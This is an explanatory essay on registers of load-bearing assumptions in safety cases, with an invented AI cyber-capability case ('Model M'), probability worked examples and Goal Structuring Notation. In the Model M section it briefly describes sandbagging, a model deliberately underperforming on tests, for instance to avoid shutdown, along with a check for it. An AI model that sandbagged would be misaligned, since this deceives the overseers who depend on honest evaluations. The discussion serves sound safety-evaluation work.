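# Registers of load-bearing assumptions in safety cases

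## Safety cases and the assumptions they leave unstated

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition comes, nearly word for word, from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), an online procedure for the Ministry's equipment projects, repeats the full definition, which also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases to justify what they are about to build or run. Since 2024, developers of advanced artificial intelligence have taken up the idea for the models they train and release.

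A safety case cannot support every premise it relies on. The premises it leaves unsupported are its assumptions, and a safety case for anything complicated has many. Most are harmless. If one of the others is missing from the document, or is on a page nobody reads, the people who approve the system are relying on a premise they have not examined. One remedy is an assumption register, which is a single maintained list of a safety case's assumptions, usually with an owner and a status for each.

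Unlike a file of test results, a safety case has to explain why the results are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", which in the paper's illustrative sketch means a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand deaths or more. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The reader presumes the system is unsafe until the writer shows otherwise.

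The meaning of "safety case" varies slightly. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, applies the term to the whole body of documents, which on a large site runs in tiers from a summary report down to experimental results. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the safety case, meaning all the arguments and evidence, from the Safety Case Report, a summary that officials sign at project milestones. An assumption can therefore be in the safety case but missing from the report, although the Ministry's template for the report has a heading for assumptions.

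Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, where plants have needed a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). Chemical plants followed after the Seveso accident of 1976, and offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement standard in 1996, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries. Over the same period regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals and left operators to show that they had met them, which suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began sketching safety cases for future AI systems, and warned that their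 writers would have to assume the results of experiments nobody had yet run. By September 2026 OpenAI was arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the older safety-case field, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases mostly argue from tests on a finished model, whereas aerospace engineers argue from design decisions taken throughout development.

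### Who writes a safety case and who reads it

Whoever creates the risk writes the safety case. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore safety official, explains that only the operator knows the installation well enough to analyse it, and that a regulator can never be there all the time. Under the British regimes Wilkinson describes, once the regulator accepts a case, it becomes an offence to run the facility in any way other than the one the case describes.

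The reviewer is the regulator, independent assessor or internal board that must judge the safety case without having written it. In British defence projects, a contractor often drafts the report, a safety committee and any appointed independent auditor review it, and an official with delegated authority signs it. For AI, Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer write the case, an internal or outside reviewer check it, and a board or regulator decide. Outside review of AI developers is new and still takes several forms. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

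Besides reviewers, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects plant operators, maintenance staff, engineers and senior managers to use the safety case. Reviewers are in the weakest position of these readers because they must find fault with an account written by people who know the system much better.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. One example from the Office for Nuclear Regulation is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that bear on the claim, such as test data, calculations or operating records. An argument explains why those facts justify adequate confidence in the claim. The top claim is the conclusion the safety case must establish, and its writers break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence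 to settle. Many writers draw the result as a diagram, using either Claims Arguments Evidence or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a dedicated symbol for assumptions.

Drafters can easily skip the argument that links evidence to a claim, so a skipped argument is a good place to look for a missing premise. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might show that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One of its claims is that the model poses no such risk through novel kinds of attack, and the evidence given is that the developer monitors for new attacks and has plans to respond. Feakins and colleagues point out that no argument connects the two. The connecting premise would have to be that monitoring catches a new attack before it does serious harm. The template doesn't state this premise, although it records a doubt about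 it as a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

### Model M

In a much shorter, imaginary case, a developer argues that its AI system, Model M, cannot materially help with cyberattacks because it fails test suite T. This is an inability argument, an argument that an AI system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing in question. Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers relied largely on such arguments, often without spelling them out.

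Suppose, following their template, that T is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string. Suppose too that "materially help" means raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The evidence is then a score on some exercises, and the claim is about what people could do to real targets. Getting from one to the other takes several steps:

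1. Model M failed T when the testers ran it.
2. If the testers got the model's best performance, and the model did not underperform on purpose, then M cannot pass T with the tools the testers gave it.
3. If users will have no better tools than the testers had, then M cannot pass T in users' hands either.
4. If the tests resemble real attacks, then M in users' hands cannot materially help with real attacks.

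Only the first line is evidence. The other three bring in four premises, and the developer's sentence contains none of them.

**The tests resemble real attacks.** Failing T is informative only if success on its challenges predicts success at the steps a real attack requires. Setting a meaningful pass mark also requires knowing how non-experts and apprentices score on T without the model. Experiments can measure those scores, but study participants do not have an attacker's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly.

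**The testers got the model's best performance.** Better prompts, a web browser, software that lets the model work through many steps, and further training on relevant data can each raise a model's score dramatically. Under the most demanding standard Goemans and colleagues propose, testers keep revising all of these until no spurious failures remain and further effort brings little improvement, but a team with a release deadline may well stop earlier.

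**The model did not underperform on purpose.** Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model might do it to avoid being shut down, for instance. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the day were capable of sandbagging, but that judgement needs fresh support before it is applied to later models. They propose checking for sandbagging by training the model on worked solutions, reasoning that a model would find it hard to keep failing tasks while testers train it to succeed at them. This check can fail if the worked solutions suit the model badly or if what it learns does not extend to new tasks.

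**Users will have no better tools than the testers had.** A state may train the model on its own private database of software vulnerabilities, and other users may keep their improvements secret. Tools also get better after release, so this premise can be true when the reviewer signs and false a year later, even if Model M hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark conservatively. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year's expected progress in prompting and tooling.

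No developer could now make Model M's inability argument for the most capable systems. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The inability argument is the easiest to follow in full, but arguments from safeguards need the same sort of premises, for example that the people who attacked the safeguards in testing were as capable as those who will attack them after deployment.

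### Assumptions, evidence, limits and hazards

A safety file holds several kinds of record that a newcomer could take for assumptions. The Ministry of Defence's ASEMS lists four of them separately: the hazard log, test and trial results, limitations on safe use, and a Master Data and Assumptions List.

| Record | What it is | Example for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A premise the argument relies on without offering support for it | Users will have no better tools than the testers had |
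| Evidence | A fact offered in support of a claim | M's score on T |
| Limit on use | A rule people must follow for the case to hold | Customers may not train M further on their own data |
| Hazard in a hazard log | A potential source of harm that the organisation tracks until it has dealt with it | M might find exploitable software flaws for an attacker |

An assumption can become a supported claim once somebody does the missing work. The Ministry expects this, because many assumptions early in a project are placeholders for trial results that do not exist yet.

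Limits on use are harder to separate from assumptions, because every limit depends on an assumption. A ban on further training supports the fourth premise only if customers obey the ban or the developer can enforce it. Buhl and colleagues use the heading "Assumptions" for both a forecast of how far the model's capabilities will improve and a rule that the developer must prepare a new safety case once the improvement exceeds the forecast. A reviewer would test the forecast against past trends, but for the rule would ask who is measuring the improvement and whether that person has the authority to act.

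An unrealistic test suite removes the reason for believing that a hazard is under control, but it is not itself a hazard. A hazard log for Model M could therefore list every way the model might cause harm, with someone assigned to each, and still contain none of the four premises.

### How a premise gets buried

A buried premise is one that the top claim depends on and that a competent reviewer would probably miss, whether or not it is written down. The people who wrote the safety case may not have known they were relying on it, may have known but not stated it, or may have recorded it where reviewers are unlikely to look.

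In the first case, nobody noticed the premise. Model M's developers may never have considered whether an attacker could have better training data than they did. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reports that some fault analyses treat external hazards separately even when one may cause another, as an earthquake can cause a tsunami. The analysts may have assumed the hazards were independent without considering whether they were.

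In the second case somebody noticed the premise but did not write it down. Suppose an engineer knows that the team ran out of time to work on T while each new prompt was still raising the score. The safety case gives only the final score. The engineer may have thought the point too obvious to mention, but there are worse reasons for leaving it out. The regulator describes a "good news culture" in which drafters play down difficulties or argue them away. It also repeats safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about "apologetic" safety cases, whose authors avoid uncomfortable truths because facing them could mean a redesign.

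In the third case, the premise is written down, but where no reviewer would find it. The engineer's remark might be in a test log that an appendix cites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation complains of main documents so detailed that readers cannot readily find the significant safety claims, and it recalls that the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft was fully accessible from only one computer terminal. It also describes a less obvious variant, in which an early part of a safety case assumes, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart for fire safety, and later parts treat the separation as a fact. A reviewer who starts at a later chapter cannot tell that the separation was only assumed.

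A required register seems best suited to assumptions that are written down but hard to find, since it puts them all in one known place. Even so, a premise could be about as hard to find among hundreds of undifferentiated entries as in an appendix. A register is less likely to help with deliberate omissions. A drafter who had a reason to leave an assumption out of the safety case has the same reason to leave it out of the register, and a requirement changes that only if someone is likely to discover the omission and hold the drafter accountable. Drafters also can't list a premise that nobody has thought of, unless compiling the register makes them think of it.

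## What makes an assumption load-bearing

Nobody can list every premise a safety case relies on, so whoever compiles a register has to choose which to include. One well-developed method of choosing comes from military planning. Around 1990, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, were helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army's planners had been projecting current trends to predict the most likely future, but after the Soviet bloc collapsed, nobody could say which future was likely. RAND's alternative was to start from the plan and identify what the planners had taken for granted.

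### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, call an assumption important if negating it would lead to significant changes in the plan. They call it vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the planners consider. Dewar's 2002 book on the same method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing". An assumption can have either property without the other. In one of the book's examples, somebody plans a restaurant dinner for two. The guest's availability that evening is load-bearing whoever the guest is, because the plan fails without it. That assumption is very vulnerable if this is a first date, but fairly safe if the guest is the planner's spouse, whose birthday they are celebrating.

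Planners can easily mistake an assumption that matters to the organisation for one that the plan depends on. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so. But its operations would be the same if it had to fight alone, so Dewar and colleagues did not count the assumption as important. The Army's draft doctrine also relied on the unstated assumption that American long-range weapons were effective. If they weren't, the doctrine was in serious trouble. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the doctrine, eight of them implicit. In the sample they published, they considered only the implicit ones arguably important.

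In a safety case, the top claim replaces the plan, and the planning horizon is the period for which the case will be in use. That period has to be definite, because every assumption is vulnerable over an unlimited time. For example, Model M's premise about users' tools is much more likely to hold for three months than for three years.

Once planners have found the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, they can do three things about them:

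- **Signposts** are events or thresholds that warn that an assumption is failing. For the dinner, a forecast of rain is a signpost for the assumption that the couple can eat outside. For Model M, it might be an outside team getting the model to pass test suite T.
- **Shaping actions** make the assumption more likely to hold. The diner takes an unreliable car to the garage. Model M's developer blocks customers from training the model further.
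- **Hedging actions** prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The diner arranges to borrow a neighbour's car. The developer builds, before release, the safeguards that a more capable Model M would need.

Hedging takes more imagination than shaping, since the planner has to treat the failure as certain and then plan again from there.

### Key assumptions in nuclear risk analysis

American nuclear engineers use a related idea, the key assumption. Broadly, they call an assumption key if a reasonable alternative to it would change the results that a decision relies on. An operator who asks the regulator for permission to change something at a plant may support the request with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the failure probabilities of equipment and people into the probability of an accident such as damage to the reactor core. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties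 Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how to handle the uncertainties in a PRA when a decision depends on it.

The nuclear test differs from Dewar's in two ways. First, a nuclear analyst replaces the assumption with an alternative that other specialists would take seriously, whereas Dewar's planner supposes it false. The nuclear test therefore includes some of what Dewar calls vulnerability, but an assumption that the whole profession shares has no serious alternative and may never count as key, however much depends on it. Second, whether an assumption is key depends on the decision. An assumption about how quickly operators respond to an alarm could be key to a request to remove an automatic system but irrelevant to a request to inspect pipes less often.

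Labelling an assumption "key" affects what the regulator examines. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, endorses the industry standard, with some exceptions, in its Regulatory Guide 1.200. If a PRA meets the guide, NRC staff do not need to review the underlying model in depth and can concentrate on key assumptions and on areas that peer reviewers have flagged. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but it makes leaving a key assumption unlabelled risky, because the peer reviewers may then be the only outsiders who look at it closely.

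### Measuring the load

Both of these tests sort assumptions into those that matter and those that don't. Probability allows for degrees. Let C be the top claim and A an assumption. By the law of total probability,

P(C) = P(C|A)P(A) + P(C|not A)(1 − P(A))

P(A) is the reviewer's confidence that the assumption is true. P(C|A) is the reviewer's confidence in the top claim if the assumption is true, and P(C|not A) is their confidence in the top claim if the assumption is false. These are degrees of justified belief, not frequencies, because there is only one Model M.

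Suppose A is the premise that users will have no better tools than the testers had, and the reviewer takes the other assumptions in the case as given. The reviewer is 90% confident of A, so P(A) is 0.9. If A is true, the top claim is very probably true as well, and P(C|A) is 0.98. If A is false, Model M might still be too weak to help an attacker, so P(C|not A) is 0.30 and not zero. Then

P(C) = 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.912

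A little algebra separates the two properties that Dewar distinguished. The confidence that the case loses because A is uncertain is

P(C|A) − P(C) = (1 − P(A)) × (P(C|A) − P(C|not A))

An assumption's vulnerability is how likely it is to be false, and its load is how far confidence would fall if it were false. Here the vulnerability is 0.1 and the load is 0.68. Their product, 0.068, is the difference between 0.98 and 0.912.

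Another assumption is that the testers' software marked every answer correctly. If Model M scored far below the pass mark, a few marking errors would hardly matter, and confidence in the top claim would fall only to 0.95. The table shows the effect on confidence for this assumption and one other, again taking the rest of the case as given each time. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Chance it is true | P(C) if true | P(C) if false | P(C) overall |
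|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users will have no better tools | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.912 |
| The software marked every answer correctly | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.977 |
| The same, but much less certain | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.965 |
| The tested model is the one released | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.979 |

The assumption about the marking software is the most doubtful, but at even odds it still weakens the case less than a quarter as much as the assumption about tools does at 90%. A reviewer who ranked these assumptions by doubtfulness alone would therefore give it too much time. The assumption in the last row bears as much load as the one in the first, but it is very unlikely to be false, so it needs little more than a quick check that the right file went out.

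An argument usually needs several assumptions. Suppose Model M's argument needs all four of its premises, and the reviewer is 95% confident of each, so none looks alarming alone. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The argument then has nearly a one in five chance of failing, although the top claim might still be true for some other reason.

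The premises are unlikely to be independent, because a rushed testing team may write poor prompts, choose unrealistic tests and skip the check for sandbagging. If the four premises were always true or false together, the chance that all were true would be 0.95. If no two could be false at once, it would be 0.80. If there were a 4% chance that the team was so rushed that all four premises were false, and the remaining doubt about each premise were independent, it would be about 0.92.

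So positive correlation makes it more likely that all the premises hold, but it also makes finding a false one much more serious. If the premises are independent, finding that one is false leaves the chance that any other is false at 5%. In the example of the rushed team, it raises that chance from 5% to about 80%. A reviewer who finds a false premise in such a case should recheck the others as well as correct it.

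### Scoring how far an assumption might be wrong

Few drafters could defend a figure like 0.30. Risk analysts in Norway, working largely on offshore oil, have developed a rougher way to rank assumptions. In 2013 Terje Aven introduced the idea of assumption deviation risk, the risk that conditions differ from what an analyst assumed. The analyst considers how large the deviation might be, how likely it is, how it would affect the consequences, and how good the knowledge behind those judgements is.

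Christine Berner and Roger Flage turned this into a classification. The analyst rates both the belief that reality will deviate from the assumption and the sensitivity of the result as either low or moderate to high, and rates the supporting knowledge as either strong or moderate to weak. For the least worrying combination, the analyst only records the assumption. For one of the more serious combinations, the analyst lists alternative assumptions, gives each a probability and averages the risk over them, as in the formula for P(C).

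*Implementing an uncertainty-based risk conceptualisation in the context of environmental risk assessment* (2019) applies an extended version to oil spills in the Arctic. The assumption that the analysts' list of initiating events, such as blowouts and process leaks, is complete is load-bearing, because a missing kind of event would matter. It is hardly vulnerable, because the analysts think a new kind is unlikely to appear after decades of drilling. They also assume that they have listed every detailed scenario by which such an event could come about. That assumption is very probably false, but it is not load-bearing, because any single missing scenario would add little risk. Whether an assumption is load-bearing also depends on the ways in which it might be false. A third assumption, that emergency measures will have no effect on a spill, is almost certainly false, but it can only be wrong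 in the safe direction, so its falsity does no harm to a claim that the risk is low enough.

A probability does not capture the strength of the knowledge behind it. Two reviewers might both put P(A) at 0.9, one after studying years of records and the other after a moment's thought. Under Flage and Aven's criteria, knowledge is strong if specialists understand the phenomena well, the assumptions are very reasonable, plenty of reliable data is available and the experts broadly agree. Knowledge is weak if the opposite of even one of these conditions is true. By that standard, most beliefs about future users' tools are weak knowledge.

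Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, applied a more numerical method to ten assumptions in a model of flooding at a French nuclear plant. For each one, they compared how far experts thought it might be wrong with how far it could be wrong before the calculated risk crossed a safety limit. One assumption was that analysts could extrapolate flood probabilities from recorded river flows to flows that had never occurred. The experts thought the true value might be 50% higher than the model's, and an increase of about 24% would cross the limit, so the assumption was rated very critical. Four of the ten assumptions, including this one, received that rating, and two were rated not critical. The other four were rated in between. The experts believed that each of these was conservative, meaning that it erred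 on the safe side, but their knowledge was weak.

These results illustrate the method but don't establish whether the plant is safe, because the team used a simplified model and an artificial safety limit. The method also covers only assumptions that change a number in the model. It can't test whether the model has the right structure, and Model M's most doubtful premise, that the tests resemble real attacks, is closer to a structural assumption.

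### Hard cases

Some assumptions matter only in combination. Suppose Model M scores 20% on T, and the inability argument holds only if the true score is below 30%. If users have better tools than the testers had, the true score is 26%. It is also 26% if the testers' prompts were poor. Neither error alone raises the score to 30%, so a drafter who supposes each assumption false in turn will conclude that neither is load-bearing. But if both are false and the effects add up, the true score is 32% and the argument fails.

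Bani-Mustafa and colleagues calculated their margins one assumption at a time, for simplicity, so the calculation itself would miss this combined effect. Their middle category partly compensates, because an analyst may rely on an assumption in that category only if the others are not critical, and must reconsider when several assumptions fall in it. Testing every combination is impractical, since fifty assumptions make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A drafter can, however, look for assumptions that draw on the same margin and enter them as one. For example, the assumption that better tools and better prompts have a combined effect of less than ten points is plainly load-bearing.

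A second argument for the top claim can make an assumption less load-bearing. Suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, and changes the top claim to cover Model M together with its filter. If users get better tools, there is still a 30% chance that the model is too weak to help. Suppose the filter works nine times in ten in the remaining 70% of cases. P(C|not A) then rises from 0.30 to 0.93. The top claim no longer depends much on the assumption about tools, though the inability argument still depends on it completely.

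This calculation adds the assumption that whatever gives users better tools does not also help them get past the filter. If the same improved software does both, P(C|not A) drops back towards 0.30. Correlation made the four necessary premises more likely to hold together, but it is dangerous here because the second argument is useful only when the first has failed. A drafter who removes the assumption about tools from the register because a filter backs it up should add the assumption that the two arguments are independent.

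Some load-bearing assumptions seem too basic to list. Model M's safety case depends on arithmetic, on the testers not having invented their results, and on the tested model being the one that customers use. If any of these were false, confidence in the top claim would collapse, so each is load-bearing by definition. Dewar gives "The sun will rise tomorrow" as an example of the trivial assumptions that fill any plan, and warns that a dangerous one can hide among them. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the boom would continue. The planner was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, which began before the company had finished considering it.

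Filtering by vulnerability is the natural way to remove trivial entries, but it is also where an error is most likely, because a premise that everyone finds too obvious to list may be one that nobody has questioned for years. Flage and Askeland (2020), in *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments*, point out that probabilities also depend on such premises. Anyone who estimates the chance of an event relies on beliefs about how the system works, even if they haven't written down any assumptions. The reviewer's estimate of 0.9 for users' tools therefore depends on assumptions too.

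### Why no register can list everything

A strict reviewer might still insist that the drafter write down everything the conclusion depends on. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that nobody can meet this demand. In the dialogue by Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises:

(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other. (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third thing.

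The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and asks why it must accept Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as a further premise, C, which it accepts, and then asks why it must accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles has to add D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on. Months later he has written down a thousand and one steps and has several million to go.

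Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that Carroll's dialogue drew no published reply in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. The usual lesson is that premises alone never produce a conclusion. The reasoner also has to apply a rule of inference, and adding the rule as another premise doesn't apply it.

A drafter can't use this as an excuse for every missing premise. The four premises missing from Model M's argument are claims about the world, and any of them could be false. Once the drafter has added them, the Tortoise may still demand a statement that the conclusion follows from the evidence and those premises. That statement would add nothing, so the drafter can leave it out. Anyone who rejects it has given up ordinary reasoning and isn't objecting to Model M in particular.

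Carroll's surplus premises are harmless, but the assumptions in software can cause harm. Manny Lehman, a computer scientist who spent decades studying how large programs change, argued that any program operating in the real world embeds an unbounded number of assumptions. The world has unlimitedly many properties and the program is finite, so its programmers must leave nearly all of them out. Leaving a property out amounts to assuming that it doesn't matter. For example, programmers who stored years as two digits were assuming that every year began with 19, which was true enough until the end of 1999.

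Unlike the Tortoise's premises, any of Lehman's could turn out to be false, and the software itself can help make them false. *Software Evolution* (Lehman and Ramil, 2003) describes how installing and using a program changes the setting in which it operates. Model M's release might also change its setting, if it attracts people to write better tools for the model.

Lehman's argument depends on counting every fact that a programmer ignored as an assumption, including facts that could never affect the program. A stricter count might give a finite number of assumptions, but there would still be far too many for anyone to write down.

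A register therefore always leaves some assumptions out, and its readers need to know how the drafter chose what to include. Suppose Model M's register has no entry for the assumption that the tested model is the one released. Without a rule for inclusion, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer judged a mix-up too unlikely to matter or never considered one. A workable rule might require an entry for any assumption that, if false, would lower confidence in the top claim below the level needed for approval, either alone or together with another false assumption. The rule could also require that a competent person be able to describe how the assumption might be false, or become false, while the case is in use. This would exclude the assumption that the sun will rise and the Tortoise's conditionals.

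A fair objection is that all of this depends on the drafter's judgement. The drafter decides what is plausible and how far confidence would fall if the assumption were false, and could remove an awkward entry by setting P(C|not A) at 0.95 instead of 0.30. More mathematics won't solve this, because choosing probabilities for the alternatives to an assumption usually requires further assumptions. Dewar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute measure of importance and that office politics will influence the choice.

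Even so, the rule is worth having because it gives reviewers a specific claim to dispute when a drafter leaves out an assumption. Under the rule, the omission commits the drafter to a definite view, for example that confidence would stay above the approval level even if users had better tools.

Dewar's team also suggest ways to involve other people in the judgement. Planners should err towards including too much, even if this makes the list longer, and should cut important assumptions only with the agreement of the organisation's leaders. Dewar recommends presenting the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages a newcomer to add anything that seems obvious but is missing. The sceptic's point still holds for premises that the drafter and the reviewer both regard as settled fact, because neither will think to apply the rule.

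## How Goal Structuring Notation records assumptions and context

Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and volunteers at the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now maintain its definition. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six kinds of element and two kinds of link. One of the elements is for assumptions, but it helps a reviewer only if drafters put their assumptions in it, and they can write a premise just as easily in three of the other five.

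### Six elements and two links

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how a goal follows from the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | A statement, or a reference to a document, by which to read a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the drafter has intentionally left unsupported |
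| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a goal, its wording or a choice of strategy |

A SupportedBy link, which has a solid arrowhead, runs down from a goal to the goals, strategy or solution supporting it, or from a strategy to the goals beneath it. An InContextOf link, which has a hollow arrowhead, runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context element, an assumption or a justification. Drafters can't attach an assumption to a solution, so an assumption about how a test was run has to go on the goal that the test supports.

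These definitions are almost word for word the same as those in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), but several of the changes listed in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) affect assumptions. Every element must now have an identifier, which used to be optional. A register needs these identifiers so that its entries can refer back to the diagram. A drafter can now repeat an assumption from one part of a large case in another, with a note of where it came from. Version 3 also added two extensions, one for arguing about confidence and one for recording challenges.

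With its four missing premises restored, Model M's argument might look like this. Each element is indented beneath the one it supports or qualifies.

- **G1** (goal): Model M cannot materially help with cyberattacks.
  - **C1** (context): "Materially help" means raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
  - **S1** (strategy): Argument by appeal to failure on test suite T.
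    - **C2** (context): Specification of test suite T.
    - **J1** (justification): Capture-the-flag challenges are a common test of hacking ability.
    - **A1** (assumption): The tests resemble real attacks.
    - **A2** (assumption): Users will have no better tools than the testers had.
    - **G2** (goal): Model M cannot pass T with the tools the testers gave it.
      - **A3** (assumption): The testers got the model's best performance.
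      - **A4** (assumption): The model did not underperform on purpose.
      - **G3** (goal): Model M scored below the pass mark on T.
        - **Sn1** (solution): Test report.

A strategy only describes a step in the reasoning. SCSC advises that a drafter should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic of the case. If the drafter deleted S1, they would have to move A1 and A2 to G1.

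### Inheritance

Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the element they are attached to, so the drafter does not need to repeat them. C1 therefore fixes the meaning of "materially help" for the entire fragment, and A1 and A2 apply to G2, G3 and anything added under them later. Justifications do not extend to the argument below, so J1 explains the choice of S1 but has no bearing on G2.

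Inheritance keeps diagrams small, but it can mislead a reviewer who sees only part of one. Someone who receives only G2 and the elements below it will see A3 and A4 but not A1 or A2. Inheritance also doesn't reliably show what depends on an assumption. G3 inherits A2, but the score that Model M got last month doesn't depend on the tools that users will have next year. If A2 is false, that undermines G1, the top goal. To find what an assumption supports, a reviewer has to trace the argument upwards, even though the assumption formally applies downwards.

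Contexts can also conflict when different teams write the modules of a large case and then join them. In one of SCSC's examples, a goal in one module requires a property to hold seven days a week, and a goal in another module is offered as support. The second goal's context limits it to operation from Monday to Friday, so it can't support the first, even if its evidence is flawless. To prevent such mismatches, each module's summary for the others must list all the context that applies to a goal, including inherited context. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* similarly advises drafters to document interactions between systems, for example by using an assumption.

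### Two of the standard's examples

In the example argument in SCSC's version 2, which is about a control system, one claim is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. Three goals support this claim, each covering one hazard. They are that the first hazard has been eliminated, that the second has a probability below one in a million per year, and that the third has a probability below one in a thousand. The drafter also recorded the assumption "All hazards have been identified".

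That assumption is load-bearing because the three goals would not address a fourth hazard that nobody thought of. The word "identified" makes the claim about hazards much easier to support by limiting it to the hazards on the list, and the assumption is that the list is complete. Because the assumption has its own oval, a reviewer can see that the argument depends on it and gives no evidence for it.

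The other example contains a drafting mistake. The goal is that a system has a failure rate below one in a million per year, and a context element attached to it reads "System has no common mode failures". In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several parts at once. Suppose the system has two channels, each with just under a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing per year, and is unsafe only if both fail. If they fail independently, the chance of both failing is just under one in a million. If one channel failure in a hundred comes from a shared cause, such as a loss of power, the chance rises to about one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit.

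SCSC recommends entering this statement as an assumption rather than as context. Both elements are attached to the goal by the same hollow arrow and apply to everything beneath it. But an assumption is by definition unsupported, so readers who see its symbol have a reason to ask whether it is true, whereas they may well take a context element for background.

### Graydon's critique

Patrick Graydon, then a researcher at Mälardalen University in Sweden, argued that the trouble with context went deeper than misplaced assumptions. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, begins with the same control system. Its top goal is "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", and attached to the goal is a context element that reads "Control System Definition". The drafter could mean any of three things:

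1. The system in operation matches the definition.
2. The definition identifies which system the goal is about.
3. The definition is a document in which the reader can look up details.

The drafter of a context element in Goal Structuring Notation may mean it as a claim, a clarification or a reference to a document. Somebody has to check a claim, because it could be false, but a clarification can't be true or false. The effect of a document reference on the argument is unclear, because readers might take anything in the document as given.

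Graydon looked for an answer in the two most authoritative definitions of the time, Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis and the first version of the Community Standard, from 2011. The first reading was ruled out by an instruction in the standard not to use context for information meant to support the validity of a claim. Neither text showed which of the other two was correct. Discussion with Kelly suggested a fourth possibility, that the lower goals inherit the clarified meaning of "Control System" rather than the document itself.

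Graydon then compared these definitions with a newer way of writing safety cases, which he, Hawkins, Kelly and Knight had proposed in 2011. An "assured safety argument" consists of an argument that the system is safe and a separate confidence argument that gives reasons to believe the first. The 2011 example is an argument that an insulin pump is adequately safe because five risks have been mitigated: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. One of its context elements reads "List of credible hazards".

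The insulin pump's safety argument fails if there is a sixth credible hazard, yet none of its goals claims that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon concluded that the context element must be supplying the missing premise. By attaching the list, the drafter implicitly asserts that it is what its name implies and that it has every property the argument below it needs, including completeness. However, the standard did not allow a context element to introduce a premise.

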